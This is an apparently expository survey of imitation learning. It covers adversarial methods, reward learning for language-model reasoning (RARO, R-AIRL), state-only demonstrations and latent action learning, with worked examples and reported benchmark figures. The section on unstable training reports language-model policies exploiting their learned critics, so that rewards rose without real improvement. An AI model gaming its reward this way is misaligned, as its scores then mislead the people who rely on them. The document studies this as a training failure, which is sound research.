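The learner needs no model of the dynamics, because the last step uses sampled runs to estimate which actions led to higher totals. Suppose the learner in the two-state world begins by choosing actions at random. If we ignore discounting and the starting state, the best critic gives these values.

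| Step | Demonstrator's share | Learner's share | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | 4% | 25% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| State 1, move | 16% | 25% | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| State 2, stay | 64% | 25% | 0.72 | 1.27 |
| State 2, move | 16% | 25% | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The best policy for these rewards always leaves state 1 and always stays in state 2, which overshoots the demonstrator's behaviour. Because the learner would now stay in state 2 too often, the next critic would give huge rewards to everything else, and the learner would swing back. GAIL avoids this by taking small steps. Osa and colleagues note that it updates its policy with TRPO, an algorithm that measures how far the new policy departs from the old one.

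With no entropy bonus, training can settle when the learner moves with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The learner's occupancy then equals the demonstrator's, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 at every step. The demonstrator's reward was assumed to be 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1, but the final critic rewards both states equally, so a new learner trained on that critic alone would have no reason to prefer either. The earlier critics don't contain the demonstrator's reward either, because their values depend on how the learner was behaving at that point in training. In the table, staying in state 1 earned little only because the learner did it more often than the demonstrator did.

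For this reason, Osa and colleagues don't fully classify GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning. A later variant, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, gives the critic a special structure to try to recover a reward that also works in new environments.

### When practice beats cloning

GAIL needs practice runs that cloning does without. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out what the learner gains from them. Their learner can act in the environment but sees no rewards and cannot query the demonstrator. In each round, their algorithm, MB-AIL, does the following:

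- It runs the current policy and adds the run to its data.
- It updates the reward towards the candidate that most favours the demonstrator over the learner's past policies.
- It keeps every model of the dynamics that explains the data nearly as well as the best one.
- It plans with the most favourable of those models, which encourages the learner to try things it knows little about.

The final policy picks one round's policy at random. The analysis assumes that the true reward and dynamics are among the candidates, that the dynamics are the same at every time step, and that every run's return lies between 0 and 1. Let B_r be the number of candidate rewards, B_m the number of candidate dynamics models and ε the permitted loss in return. Leaving out smaller terms, MB-AIL needs about

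σ_E² log B_r / ε² recorded runs and σ² (d log B_m + log B_r) / ε² practice runs.

Here σ_E² is the variance of the demonstrator's return, and σ² is the largest variance under any policy the learner might choose. The eluder dimension, d, is roughly the number of observations the learner needs before it can predict the rest. Neither bound grows with the horizon, apart from logarithmic factors.

The next table compares the number of recordings needed with the number needed for cloning. B is again the number of candidate policies. For MB-AIL, unlike for cloning, σ² includes randomness in the environment as well as in the demonstrator's choices.

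| Demonstrator | Dynamics | Cloning | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Either | σ² log B / ε² | σ² log B_r / ε² |
| Deterministic | Random | log B / ε | σ² log B_r / ε² |
| Deterministic | Deterministic | log B / ε | log B_r / ε |

Practice therefore reduces the number of demonstrations needed when the set of possible rewards is much simpler than the set of possible policies. If only one reward is possible, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

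Cloning has the advantage when a deterministic demonstrator acts in an unpredictable world. If moves in the two-state world sometimes failed, one visit to state 1 would still show that the strict demonstrator tries to move when in that state, but estimating the share of time it spends in each state would take many runs. With σ² = 0.25 and a permitted loss of 0.01, MB-AIL has the better bound only if log B is more than about 25 times log B_r.

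Li and colleagues also proved lower bounds for every imitation algorithm. On their hardest tasks, any learner needs on the order of σ²/ε² recordings, however much it practises. With N recordings, it also needs on the order of σ² (log B_m)² e^(−N) / ε² practice runs. They conclude that MB-AIL's use of practice is close to optimal when recordings are scarce. That case is narrow, because the factor e^(−N) makes the second bound negligible after a modest number of recordings, and the first bound already requires many unless σ² is about as small as ε².

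The experiments used 64 recorded runs on three simulated walking tasks, with three random seeds. On Humanoid, the hardest task, the demonstrator scored 5,885 and MB-AIL scored 5,816. Cloning scored 343, GAIL scored 1,614, and OPT-AIL, an earlier adversarial method without a dynamics model, scored 2,014. The differences were smaller on the other two tasks, and on Walker2d OPT-AIL scored slightly higher than MB-AIL (4,238 against 4,170). MB-AIL needed between 60,000 and 120,000 practice steps per task, while OPT-AIL needed between 210,000 and 320,000.

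Another test supports the idea that rewards are simpler than policies. Halving the width of the reward network barely changed the score, while cutting the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256 lowered the score from 4,170 to 705. However, network width is only a rough measure of the number of candidate rewards or policies.

### A critic that compares actions

OVI, the query-based algorithm of Viano and colleagues, has a critic too, but it estimates the value of actions instead of classifying steps. The method rests on an identity for the return the learner loses relative to the demonstrator:

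loss = Σ over steps of E[Q(s, demonstrator's action) − Q(s, learner's action)],

where the states s come from the learner's own runs and Q is the demonstrator's value function. Since Q is unknown, the critic picks whichever candidate makes the demonstrator's actions look most superior to the learner's. The learner then raises the probability of actions with high Q, and the two alternate. OVI settles the policy for one time step before going on to the next, so that the states for each step stay fixed while the learner works on it.

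With returns between 0 and 1, A actions and B_v candidate value functions, OVI needs at most about H⁵ log A log B_v / ε⁴ queries. A variant reduces this to about H³ log B_v / ε², although the number of practice runs it needs still grows with 1/ε⁴. These bounds are high, and they grow faster with the horizon than those for cloning or DAgger. Their advantage is that they don't depend on the number of candidate policies.

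Without queries, this saving disappears. Viano and colleagues constructed two-step tasks with X states and only two candidate value functions. On these tasks, any learner that has only recordings needs on the order of X/ε of them. Learners that derive their policy from value functions alone can do even worse. In a three-state example, such a learner loses at least a quarter of the achievable return, however many recordings it has, because it splits its choices equally between actions that look equally valuable. The demonstrator takes only one of those actions, so the learner regularly enters a state that the recordings don't cover.

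Li and colleagues need no demonstrations when the reward is known, yet Viano and colleagues' learner was slow to master some tasks even with the exact reward. The dynamics of those tasks explain the difference, because log B_m grows with the number of states, and MB-AIL would need more practice runs as it grows.

### Answers without the reasoning behind them

Many data sets pair questions with good answers but don't record how the writer arrived at them. A language model that reasons before answering therefore has labels for its final tokens and none for the steps in between. Maximising the probability of the recorded answers would mean computing

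π(a|q) = Σ π(a, z|q),

the probability of answer a to question q, summed over every possible piece of reasoning z. There are far too many to add up.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) learns a reward for the answer and lets the model find its own reasoning to reach high-reward answers. With a penalty of strength β for departing from a reference model, the best policy for a reward r gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r/β). The gradient for r then has the same form as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, so training raises the reward of the demonstrator's answers and lowers the reward of the model's own.

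In RARO, the critic is also a reasoning language model. It compares the demonstrator's answer with the policy's and either identifies the demonstrator's or declares a tie. The paper calls this a *relativistic* critic. If the critic judged one answer at a time, it would end up guessing as the policy improved, which would add noise to training.

In the mathematical tasks, the critic scores 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so it does better to choose a tie whenever its chance of being correct is below 55%. The policy scores 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. When the two answers are equally good, the policy can then score a steady 0.6 instead of 0 or 1 at random. The critic and the policy share one set of network weights. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

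The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, none of them previously trained to reason, on three tasks:

- **Countdown:** combine four numbers to make 24, with GPT-5 supplying the demonstrations.
- **DeepMath:** answer general mathematics questions, using about 103,000 problems with their final answers but no solutions.
- **Poetry:** write a poem to a prompt, with about 40,000 published poems as demonstrations. GPT-5 compared each new poem with the original.

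The table gives accuracy on the first two tasks and the share of comparisons won against the human poem on the third, all in per cent.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers plus explanations the model made up | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Preference training (demonstrator's answer over the model's) | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
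| Rewarding reasoning that makes the recorded answer probable | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO beat every method that works without a checker. It came close to training with a checker on Countdown but scored 7 to 10 points lower on DeepMath at all three model sizes. Its advantage over fine-tuning depends on how many tokens it has for reasoning. With 256 tokens, RARO scored 33.1% on Countdown, below the fine-tuned model's 40.7%. With 4,096 tokens, RARO reached 61.3%, while the fine-tuned model did not improve. After training, using the critic to choose among 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised the 7B model's DeepMath score to 68.4%.

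The poetry result is better evidence than the mathematical results about tasks whose answers can't be checked. On DeepMath the recorded answer is the correct one, so a critic that sees it next to the policy's answer can do much of what a checker does by comparing the two. The critic can't judge poems this way. Winning a quarter of comparisons is a large gain over 5.9%, but a single model judged them, and it preferred the human poem most of the time.

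### Rewards for individual steps

A reward for the final answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Viano and colleagues give a theoretical reason to reward partial responses. A learner that scores only complete responses may have to search all of them, and their number grows exponentially with length. OVI instead makes one set of updates per token, but it must be able to query the demonstrator, which is impossible with a fixed data set.

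Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn step-level rewards from demonstrations alone. Unlike RARO's data, these demonstrations include the reasoning, but nobody has marked which steps are right. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a critic to estimate the probability D that a token belongs to good reasoning, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). The critic can score the last token only (*sparse*), every fifteenth token (*interval*) or every token (*dense*).

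The critic learns to tell good solutions from bad ones, not just who wrote them. The good examples are the demonstrator's solutions and any of the policy's that reach the same final answer. The bad ones are the policy's other attempts and copies of the demonstrator's solutions with errors deliberately added. In a test with a 3B model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 31% with a plain GAIL critic, which separates demonstrator from policy, and 56% with a critic that used agreement between answers. The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 when the deliberate errors were added. The plain GAIL critic had evidently learned style more than sound reasoning.

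Fanconi and colleagues tested three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and on MedReason, a set of medical exam questions. When the best of three reward types was used for each comparison, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine. The gains on GSM8K were 14 to 16 points, for example from 70.1% to 85.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. On the other two sets, the gains were at most about 2.5 points, close to the margin of error, and Llama3.1-8B did better with supervised fine-tuning on both. On the much harder AIME competition problems, every version solved fewer than 5%.

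Training with an answer checker beat R-AIRL in all nine comparisons, by roughly 1 to 5 points. The gap may be small because R-AIRL's critic learns from nearly the same information as the checker provides. When the demonstrator's answer is correct, agreeing with it is the same as being correct. This reliance on agreement also means that R-AIRL, unlike RARO, needs answers that a program can compare. The main results don't include the models' scores before training. RARO's results show that fine-tuning can make a capable model worse, so part of R-AIRL's lead may come from avoiding that damage.

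The step-level rewards are more useful for diagnosis. The researchers changed one number or arithmetic operator in correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. With the dense Llama critic, this fall came within one token of the error 66% of the time, about 54 points above chance. The test favoured the critic, because it had trained on the same kinds of errors. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions also improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, raised the weakest GSM8K policy's accuracy to only 55.7%.

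### Unstable training and exploited critics

That weakest policy was trained with the dense reward. Qwen2.5-7B reached 38.4% accuracy with it, compared with 85.8% with the sparse reward. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the failure to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy. The dense reward also doesn't direct learning to particular steps, because R-AIRL averages the token rewards and applies the result to the whole solution. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy on new questions did not, and this happened more often with denser rewards. A rising reward is therefore poor evidence that the policy is improving, as is a critic whose accuracy has fallen to 50%.

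In RARO's tests, a policy exploited its critic more directly. Normally, half of the critic's training examples come from a store of the policy's past answers. When Cai and colleagues removed this store, the critic forgot the policy's earlier tricks, so the policy could cycle through the same set. After about 300 updates, the critic's results swung widely, and it eventually called everything a tie, which stopped the policy from learning. On DeepMath with the 1.5B model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as supervised fine-tuning.

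Removing the critic's own reasoning had a similar effect, with constant ties and 35.9% accuracy. Judging answers one at a time gave 36.9%, and removing the tie option gave 38.6%. Using separate networks for the two roles gave 39.4%, a drop of only about one standard deviation.

R-AIRL also keeps a store of past solutions. It trains the critic alone for 250 steps before the policy starts to learn, then updates the critic three times for each policy update. Limiting the size of the rewards made little difference. Accuracy was between 52% and 58% at every setting, including no limit.

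These measures keep training stable on mathematics. A RARO update takes 15% to 32% longer than one with an answer checker, and Cai and colleagues also needed more updates to reach the same accuracy on Countdown. On poetry, the policy's reward, the critic's reward and the validation score all still oscillated with the full method, though the validation score rose overall. The critic's preferences among answers could also change greatly during training, and Cai and colleagues could not extract a stable set of criteria from its explanations.

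## Demonstrations that show states but not actions

Cloning and most adversarial methods need the demonstrator's actions, which videos and motion-capture recordings don't contain. Even if they did, a robot with electric motors couldn't copy the forces in a person's muscles. In their survey *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out that a learner that doesn't need actions can imitate a demonstrator whose body works differently, as when a slow robot imitates a fast one.

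A *state-only demonstration* is a trajectory without actions. A learner can infer the missing actions and clone them, or ignore them and practise until it visits the same states as the demonstrator in the same proportions. Both methods require the learner to find out how its own actions change the state.

### What the states determine

Suppose first that the learner knows the dynamics and has unlimited state-only data. For each state s the demonstrator visits, the data give the probability q(s′|s) of each next state s′. This distribution is a mixture over the actions:

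q(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a).

Only the policy π is unknown. If a second policy fits equally well, let d(a) be the difference between the two policies' probabilities for action a. Subtracting one policy's equation from the other's gives Σₐ d(a) P(s′|s,a) = 0 for every s′. The d(a) sum to zero because each policy's probabilities sum to 1.

The only solution is d = 0 for every demonstrator policy if and only if the actions' next-state distributions are *affinely independent*, meaning that none is a weighted average of the others, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. If the distributions are dependent, any policy that uses every action can shift some probability between actions without changing the distribution of observed states. A policy that leaves some actions unused may still be the only one consistent with the observed states. For example, if only one action is certain to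 lead to state 2 and the demonstrator always arrives there, it must be using that action.

With n possible next states, at most n distributions can be affinely independent, so at most two actions can be distinguished in a two-state world. Those actions need not always succeed. Suppose a move in the two-state world succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. When the original demonstrator remains in state 1, nobody can tell whether it chose to stay or tried to move. But it leaves state 1 on 40% of its visits, and dividing by the success rate of 0.5 gives the correct probability of trying to move, 0.8. Unlimited data therefore determine the policy even though they don't determine the individual actions. The estimate is less precise, with a standard error of about 0.10 after 100 visits, compared with 0.04 when moves always succeed.

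Now let moves always succeed again and add a third action, *ride*, which has the same effect as *move*. The demonstrator leaves state 1 with probability 0.8 and state 2 with probability 0.2. Any policy whose probabilities of moving and riding add up to those figures in each state fits the demonstrations. The table gives long-run averages for three such policies, with each step in state 2 worth 1.

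| How the agent changes state | Time in state 2 | Reward per step if riding is free | Reward per step if each ride costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Half moves, half rides | 80% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Always rides | 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The state sequences don't show which action the demonstrator used or the demonstrator's cost for riding. Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021), in *MobILE*, conclude that without further assumptions no learner can minimise an action-dependent cost from states alone. If the reward depends only on states, or on pairs of successive states, the ambiguity doesn't matter, because policies with the same q in every visited state produce the same distribution of state sequences and so earn the same return. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* accepts the ambiguity because it aims to reproduce the demonstrator's effect on the environment.

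### Inferring the missing actions

An *inverse dynamics model* estimates P(a|s,s′), the probability that action a produced the change from state s to state s′. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) presents a method, BCO, that uses such a model to fill in the missing action labels.

1. The learner acts at random and records its states and actions.
2. It fits the inverse model to these records.
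3. For each pair of successive states in the demonstrations, it takes the model's most probable action as the label.
4. It clones the labelled demonstrations.

The learner can then run the cloned policy for a while, add the new records to its data and repeat the last three steps. The inverse model uses only the part of the state that describes the learner's own body, so the same model can be used for many tasks. For a robot arm reaching for a target, that part includes the joint angles but not the target's position.

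Without the optional repetition, all the practice happens before anyone gives a demonstration. In simulated tests, the random phase lasted from 1,000 steps for balancing a pole on a cart to 500,000 for Ant. GAIL could use the demonstrator's actions but needed at least 40 times as many steps to reach the same performance. BCO equalled the demonstrator at pole balancing and came close to GAIL on Ant, but it did worse than the other methods at driving a car up a hill. Repeating the procedure after the demonstrations improved the results, but on Ant it took another 0.6 to 9.7 million practice steps.

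The method has a weakness that more random practice doesn't cure. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, show it with Bayes' rule. If β is the policy that gathered the practice data, then

P(a|s,s′) is proportional to P(s′|s,a) β(a|s).

The inferred action therefore depends partly on how the learner chose actions during practice. Suppose half of all moves fail in the two-state world. When a random learner remains in state 1, the probability that it tried to move is 1/3. For the original demonstrator, the probability is 2/3. BCO uses the learner's probability, so it labels every repeated state "stay". The cloned policy then moves with probability 0.4 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, half as often as the demonstrator.

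This clone still spends 80% of its time in state 2, but a clone of the strict demonstrator, which always moves in state 1, would earn less. The strict demonstrator takes two steps on average to leave state 1, while its clone takes four.

Using the model's probabilities instead of its best guess and refitting the model on fresh data from each new policy would correct the error. For the original demonstrator, the estimated probability of moving in state 1 would start at 0.5, rise to 0.60, then 0.66, then 0.69, and approach 0.8.

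Kidambi and colleagues note that the inverse model can identify the action with certainty only if no two actions can lead from the same state to the same next state. Deterministic dynamics do not guarantee this. In the riding example, the model's choice between "move" and "ride" would only reflect how often the learner had tried each.

Even with correct labels, BCO has the same compounding errors as cloning. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* reports that it did well at balancing a double pendulum but poorly at walking and hopping. The paper suggests that the clones strayed from the demonstrations early and never got as far as walking.

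### Matching states or pairs of states

The alternative is to have a critic compare the states that the demonstrator and the learner visit. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* gives GAIL's critic pairs of successive states instead of state-action pairs and otherwise keeps the same training loop. On simulated tasks with exact joint positions, it performed about as well as GAIL. With only camera images, it fell short of the demonstrator but matched a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same kind of images with the true reward.

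Comparing single states instead of pairs loses information. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a demonstrator that goes round a circle clockwise and a learner that goes round it anticlockwise. Both visit every point equally often. In the two-state world, the original demonstrator and the sluggish one, which moves half as often, both spend 80% of their time in state 2. Pairs distinguish them, because 16% of the original's steps go from state 1 to state 2, compared with 8% of the sluggish one's. But matching pairs requires a body that can make the same transitions as the demonstrator's, so some methods match single states when the bodies differ.

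Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, match single states and also produce a reward function that remains useful after training. Their algorithm trains an entropy-regularised agent on the current reward r_θ(s), estimates how often the agent and the demonstrator visit each state, and adjusts the parameters θ to bring the two distributions closer. Let ρ_E(s) be the demonstrator's share of time in state s and ρ_θ(s) the agent's. For one common measure of the distance between them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gradient is

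−(1/αH) cov( Σₜ ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ_θ(sₜ), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) ),

where α is the weight of the agent's bonus for randomness, H is the horizon, and the covariance is taken over the agent's runs. Reducing the distance therefore raises the reward of states that tend to occur in the same runs as places the agent visits too seldom. When the distributions match, every ratio is 1, the first sum is the same for every run, and the covariance is zero.

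In the two-state world, an agent that acts at random spends half its time in each state. The ratios are then 0.4 for state 1 and 1.6 for state 2, so the reward for state 2 rises. With α = 1, it settles at log 4 above the reward for state 1, as in the maximum-entropy calculation.

A lasting reward is useful when the learner's body changes. Ni and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then disabled two of its legs. A policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −30 on the damaged one. A new policy trained with the f-IRL reward scored 141, and one trained with the true reward scored 316.

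### FAIL: one time step at a time

Sun and colleagues proposed a method with a guarantee, forward adversarial imitation learning (FAIL). It learns a separate policy for each time step, starting with the first. At step h, it does the following:

1. It runs the policies it has already learned to reach a state x, takes one action a uniformly at random, and records the next state x′. It repeats this n times.
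2. It collects n states, y, that the demonstrator reached at step h + 1.
3. It finds the policy π for step h that solves

   min over π of max over f of { (1/n) Σ A π(a|x) f(x′) − (1/n) Σ f(y) }.

4. It fixes this policy and goes on to the next step.

Here f is a critic, a function that gives each state a number, and A is the number of actions. The algorithm chooses the critic whose average differs most between the learner's next states and the demonstrator's, and it chooses the policy to make this difference small. Because the learner chose each action with probability 1/A, weighting the records by A π(a|x) shows what would have happened under π, so the algorithm can test many policies on the same data.

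Suppose every run of the two-state world starts in state 1. After one step, 80% of the demonstrator's runs are in state 2, so the only solution to the first game is to move with probability 0.8. The demonstrator's share in state 2 stays at 80% at every later step. Let p be the probability of moving from state 1 and q the probability of moving from state 2. Any policy with p = 4q fits these later steps, including one that never moves (p = q = 0). A learner that stops moving after the first step therefore matches the demonstrator's distribution at every step and earns the same average return, although a fifth of its runs stay in state 1 permanently.

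FAIL's guarantee accordingly covers the return and not the behaviour. Sun and colleagues assume that the cost of a run is at most 1 and depends on its final state. With B candidate policies and F candidate critics per step, about

HA log(BF) / ε²

practice runs keep the extra cost below the order of H²(ε + e). The number of distinct states doesn't appear, so the bound can apply to camera images. The term e, an average form of the *inherent Bellman error*, measures how poorly the critics for one step can represent the expected value of the next step's critics. More data doesn't reduce it, but it vanishes in some cases, for example when the dynamics and the demonstrator's policy change smoothly from state to state and the critics include all suitably smooth functions.

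Allowing every possible critic would also make e zero, but then the method could not generalise. Two finite sets of photographs almost never share an image, so an unrestricted critic could perfectly separate the demonstrator's photographs from those of any learner, good or bad.

If the demonstrator is available during training, it can take over for one step from a state the learner has reached, showing the learner the next state but not the action. These one-step takeovers remove e and reduce the extra cost to the order of Hε, much as DAgger's queries do when actions are visible.

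### MobILE: exploring while imitating

FAIL cannot reuse data from one time step at another, which makes it inefficient on long tasks. MobILE, by Kidambi and colleagues, learns one policy for all steps and a *forward* model of the dynamics, P(s′|s,a). Unlike the correct inverse model, the correct forward model does not depend on which policy gathered the data. Each round of MobILE has four parts.

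1. The learner runs its current policy and adds the states and actions to its records.
2. It refits the forward model.
3. It computes a bonus b(s,a), which is large where the model is uncertain.
4. It uses the model to find the policy that solves

   min over π of max over f of { E_π[f(s) − b(s,a)] − E_demo[f(s)] }.

The function f is now a possible cost for each state. The bonus is small in familiar parts of the environment, so the learner has to match the demonstrator's states there, but the learner can explore unfamiliar parts because the bonus cancels the critic's penalty. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train two neural networks on the same records and set the bonus by how much their predictions differ.

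The proof relies on optimism. The theoretical bonus is large enough to cover the worst effect of the model's errors, so the demonstrator's policy never looks worse in the model than it really is. MobILE picks a policy that looks about as good as the demonstrator's or better. If that policy then does worse in the real environment, the model must have been wrong about some part of the run, and the run provides data about that part. MB-AIL, the 2025 algorithm that plans with the most favourable plausible model, applies the same principle to demonstrations that include actions.

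With S states, A actions, T practice rounds and N sampled demonstrator states, the best policy found has an extra cost of at most about

H³S √(A/T) + H √(log F / N),

leaving out logarithmic factors in the first term. Practice reduces the first term, and demonstrations reduce the second. The result holds for random dynamics and random demonstrators, and also when several actions have the same effect.

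### What the missing labels cost

Kidambi and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid exploring. In their example, each run involves a single choice among A actions, and the next state is a number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The distribution's mean is Δ for one good action and 0 for the others. Higher numbers are better, and the demonstrator always takes the good action. With unlimited state-only data, the learner can work out Δ but not which action is good, because the data look the same whichever it is.

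Distinguishing a mean of Δ from a mean of 0 takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials per action, or A/Δ² in total. If Δ is ¼√(A/T), the total is 16T, far more than the T rounds available. The *regret* is the total return that the learner loses relative to the demonstrator over all rounds. For at least one choice of the good action, it is no less than

√(AT) / 16.

With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, this comes to 62.5, a quarter of what a learner would lose by never choosing the good action. The average loss per round shrinks as √(A/T), so the number of rounds needed to reach a given average loss grows in proportion to A. Exploring at random is worse, because its regret on problems of this type can grow as T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over a million rounds, that is a factor of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

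For comparison, Kidambi and colleagues cite a bound for cloning in which the loss is at most about H²√(S log A / N), so the number of labelled demonstrations needed grows only logarithmically with A. They call the difference an exponential gap, but the lower bound counts the learner's interactions with the environment, while the cloning bound counts demonstrations. The gap therefore doesn't mean that a state-only learner needs exponentially more demonstrations. In the example, the learner has infinitely many, and the demonstration term in MobILE's bound doesn't grow with A.

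Action labels reduce the amount of practice a learner needs. In this example, a single labelled demonstration would identify the good action, so the learner would have nothing to explore. Knowing the dynamics would do the same, so the lower bound applies only to learners that have to discover what their actions do.

State-only demonstrations are still far better than none. Sun and colleagues describe a branching maze with two actions at each junction and 2ᴴ − 1 states, more than a million when H = 20. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning needs on the order of 2ᴴ runs to find the best route. A learner that has seen the states along that route can try the actions at each junction until it reaches the right next state, which takes on the order of H runs.

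### Early results and current methods

The standard tests of these methods date mostly from 2018 to 2021 and used small simulated bodies, usually in MuJoCo. In most of them, the learner received exact positions and speeds instead of video, and the demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward.

Sun and colleagues compared FAIL with a version of GAIL whose critic took single states as input. FAIL did better on two 50-step arm-reaching tasks, especially when the only reward was for reaching the target. GAIL did better in some settings of a 100-step swimming task, which fits FAIL's difficulty with long horizons.

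With one demonstrated trajectory, f-IRL reached 93% of the demonstrator's return on Hopper, 90% on Walker2d, 94% on HalfCheetah and 82% on Ant. With ten trajectories, MobILE averaged 111% on Hopper and 98% on Walker2d. It learned more slowly without its exploration bonus, and on some tasks it failed to match the demonstrator.

The two papers report very different results for cloning with recorded actions. In Ni and colleagues' tests, cloning with 16 trajectories reached only 16% of the demonstrator's return on Hopper and 8% on Walker2d. Kidambi and colleagues found that, with reasonable tuning, it nearly solved these tasks with ten trajectories. The figures are not directly comparable, because Kidambi and colleagues used weaker demonstrators (a return of about 2,000 on Walker2d, compared with 5,344) and runs of 400 steps. Still, Ni and colleagues' set-up probably explains much of cloning's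 poor performance in their tests. Kidambi and colleagues attribute cloning's success to the tasks' deterministic dynamics. When they added noise to the pole-balancing task, cloning failed but MobILE still solved it.

Several methods could learn without any new practice by 2025, according to Burnwal and colleagues. LobsDICE and SMODICE combine state-only demonstrations with old records of the learner's own states and actions, which may be of any quality. They estimate an occupancy that is close to the demonstrator's and supported by the old records, then clone the recorded actions, weighted to match that occupancy. This requires solving a single minimisation problem rather than training a critic and a policy against each other. But the old records must cover the relevant behaviour, since the learner can't explore to fill the gaps.

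Other researchers reuse old practice data to train the critic, and one group replaced the critic's usual network with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and reported steadier training. When the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's, newer methods first identify which of the demonstrator's transitions the learner can make and give little or no weight to the rest.

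Learning from demonstrations filmed from another viewpoint remains difficult, and many methods cope only with small changes in camera angle. Measuring success is also an open problem, because most studies report only the learner's return, and very different behaviour can earn the same return. For example, the learner that takes one step in the two-state world and then stands still matches the demonstrator's return without copying its behaviour.

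## Inferring unseen actions from video

BCO, FAIL and MobILE all need a learner that can act in its environment, because the learner finds out what actions do by trying them. *Latent action learning* starts from video alone. It sorts the changes between successive frames into codes, trains a policy to predict the codes, and then maps each code to a real action. The last step usually needs some recordings with action labels, but often very few.

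### The three stages of LAPO

*Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) introduced the standard method, LAPO (latent action policies). Unlike BCO, LAPO trains its inverse model without true actions.

1. Two neural networks train together on the video. The *inverse model* receives the frames before and after a step, o and o′, and outputs a code z, the *latent action*. The *forward model* receives only o and z and predicts o′. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction.
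2. The inverse model labels every step of the video with a code, and a policy learns by cloning to predict the code from the current frame.
3. A small network, the *decoder*, learns from a few labelled steps to turn codes into real actions. If the learner can also practise and receive rewards, reinforcement learning can improve the result.

The inverse model's input includes o′, the frame that the forward model has to predict. If z could hold a whole image, the inverse model could copy o′ into it and the forward model could copy it out, which would make the prediction perfect but z useless as an action. LAPO therefore restricts z with *vector quantisation*, which replaces the inverse model's output with the nearest entry in a limited, learned list. The forward model already has o, so z only needs to describe what changed. In a deterministic environment, the agent's action is a very compact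 description of that change.

Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark, using about 8 million frames of play by a skilled policy. With fewer than 256 labelled steps for the decoder, LAPO matched a policy trained from scratch for 4 million steps. After 4 million steps of reinforcement learning, LAPO's policy matched the demonstrator on average, while reinforcement learning from scratch reached 44% of the demonstrator's score.

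Without practice, adding more labels eventually stopped helping, probably because a code can stand for different actions in different states and the decoder's only input is the code. In the game BigFish, for example, each real action had four separate clusters of codes. In games that show only the player's surroundings, the codes also had to describe scenery that came into view, because the forward model could not predict it. If an action has a delayed effect, the code marks when the effect becomes visible.

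### What video alone can determine

Video has no action labels, so a learner can swap two of its action codes everywhere without changing its predictions. It can therefore recover the actions at best *up to relabelling*, meaning that each action has one code, different actions have different codes, and the correspondence is the same in every state. Latent actions are identifiable if unlimited video guarantees recovery up to relabelling. A few action labels can then be used to match each code to its action.

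The two-state world shows how recovery can fail. Suppose there are two codes, A and B. The table gives two ways to use them.

| Step in the video | Real action | Code by change | Code by destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 1 | Stay | A | A |
| State 1 to state 2 | Move | B | B |
| State 2 to state 2 | Stay | A | B |
| State 2 to state 1 | Move | B | A |

Coding by change and coding by destination both let the forward model predict every frame perfectly. Coding by change recovers the actions up to relabelling, but coding by destination only copies the next frame. Two codes are enough to do this because there are only two distinct frames.

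A decoder given only the code then gets some actions wrong. For the original demonstrator, B accompanies "stay" on 64% of all steps and "move" on 16%, so the decoder maps B to "stay", the more likely action. It maps A to "move" for the same reason. The resulting agent moves with probability 0.2 in both states and spends half its time in state 2, compared with the demonstrator's 80%.

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, proved that this can't happen under certain conditions. The theorem covers a finite set of actions, at least as many codes as actions, and dynamics without chance. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the inverse model's uncertainty about which code to use. Both models must respond continuously to changes in the frames. There are four further assumptions:

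- For each action, the next frame varies continuously with the current one.
- Different actions in the same frame always lead to different next frames.
- The frames in which the demonstrator takes a given action form one connected region.
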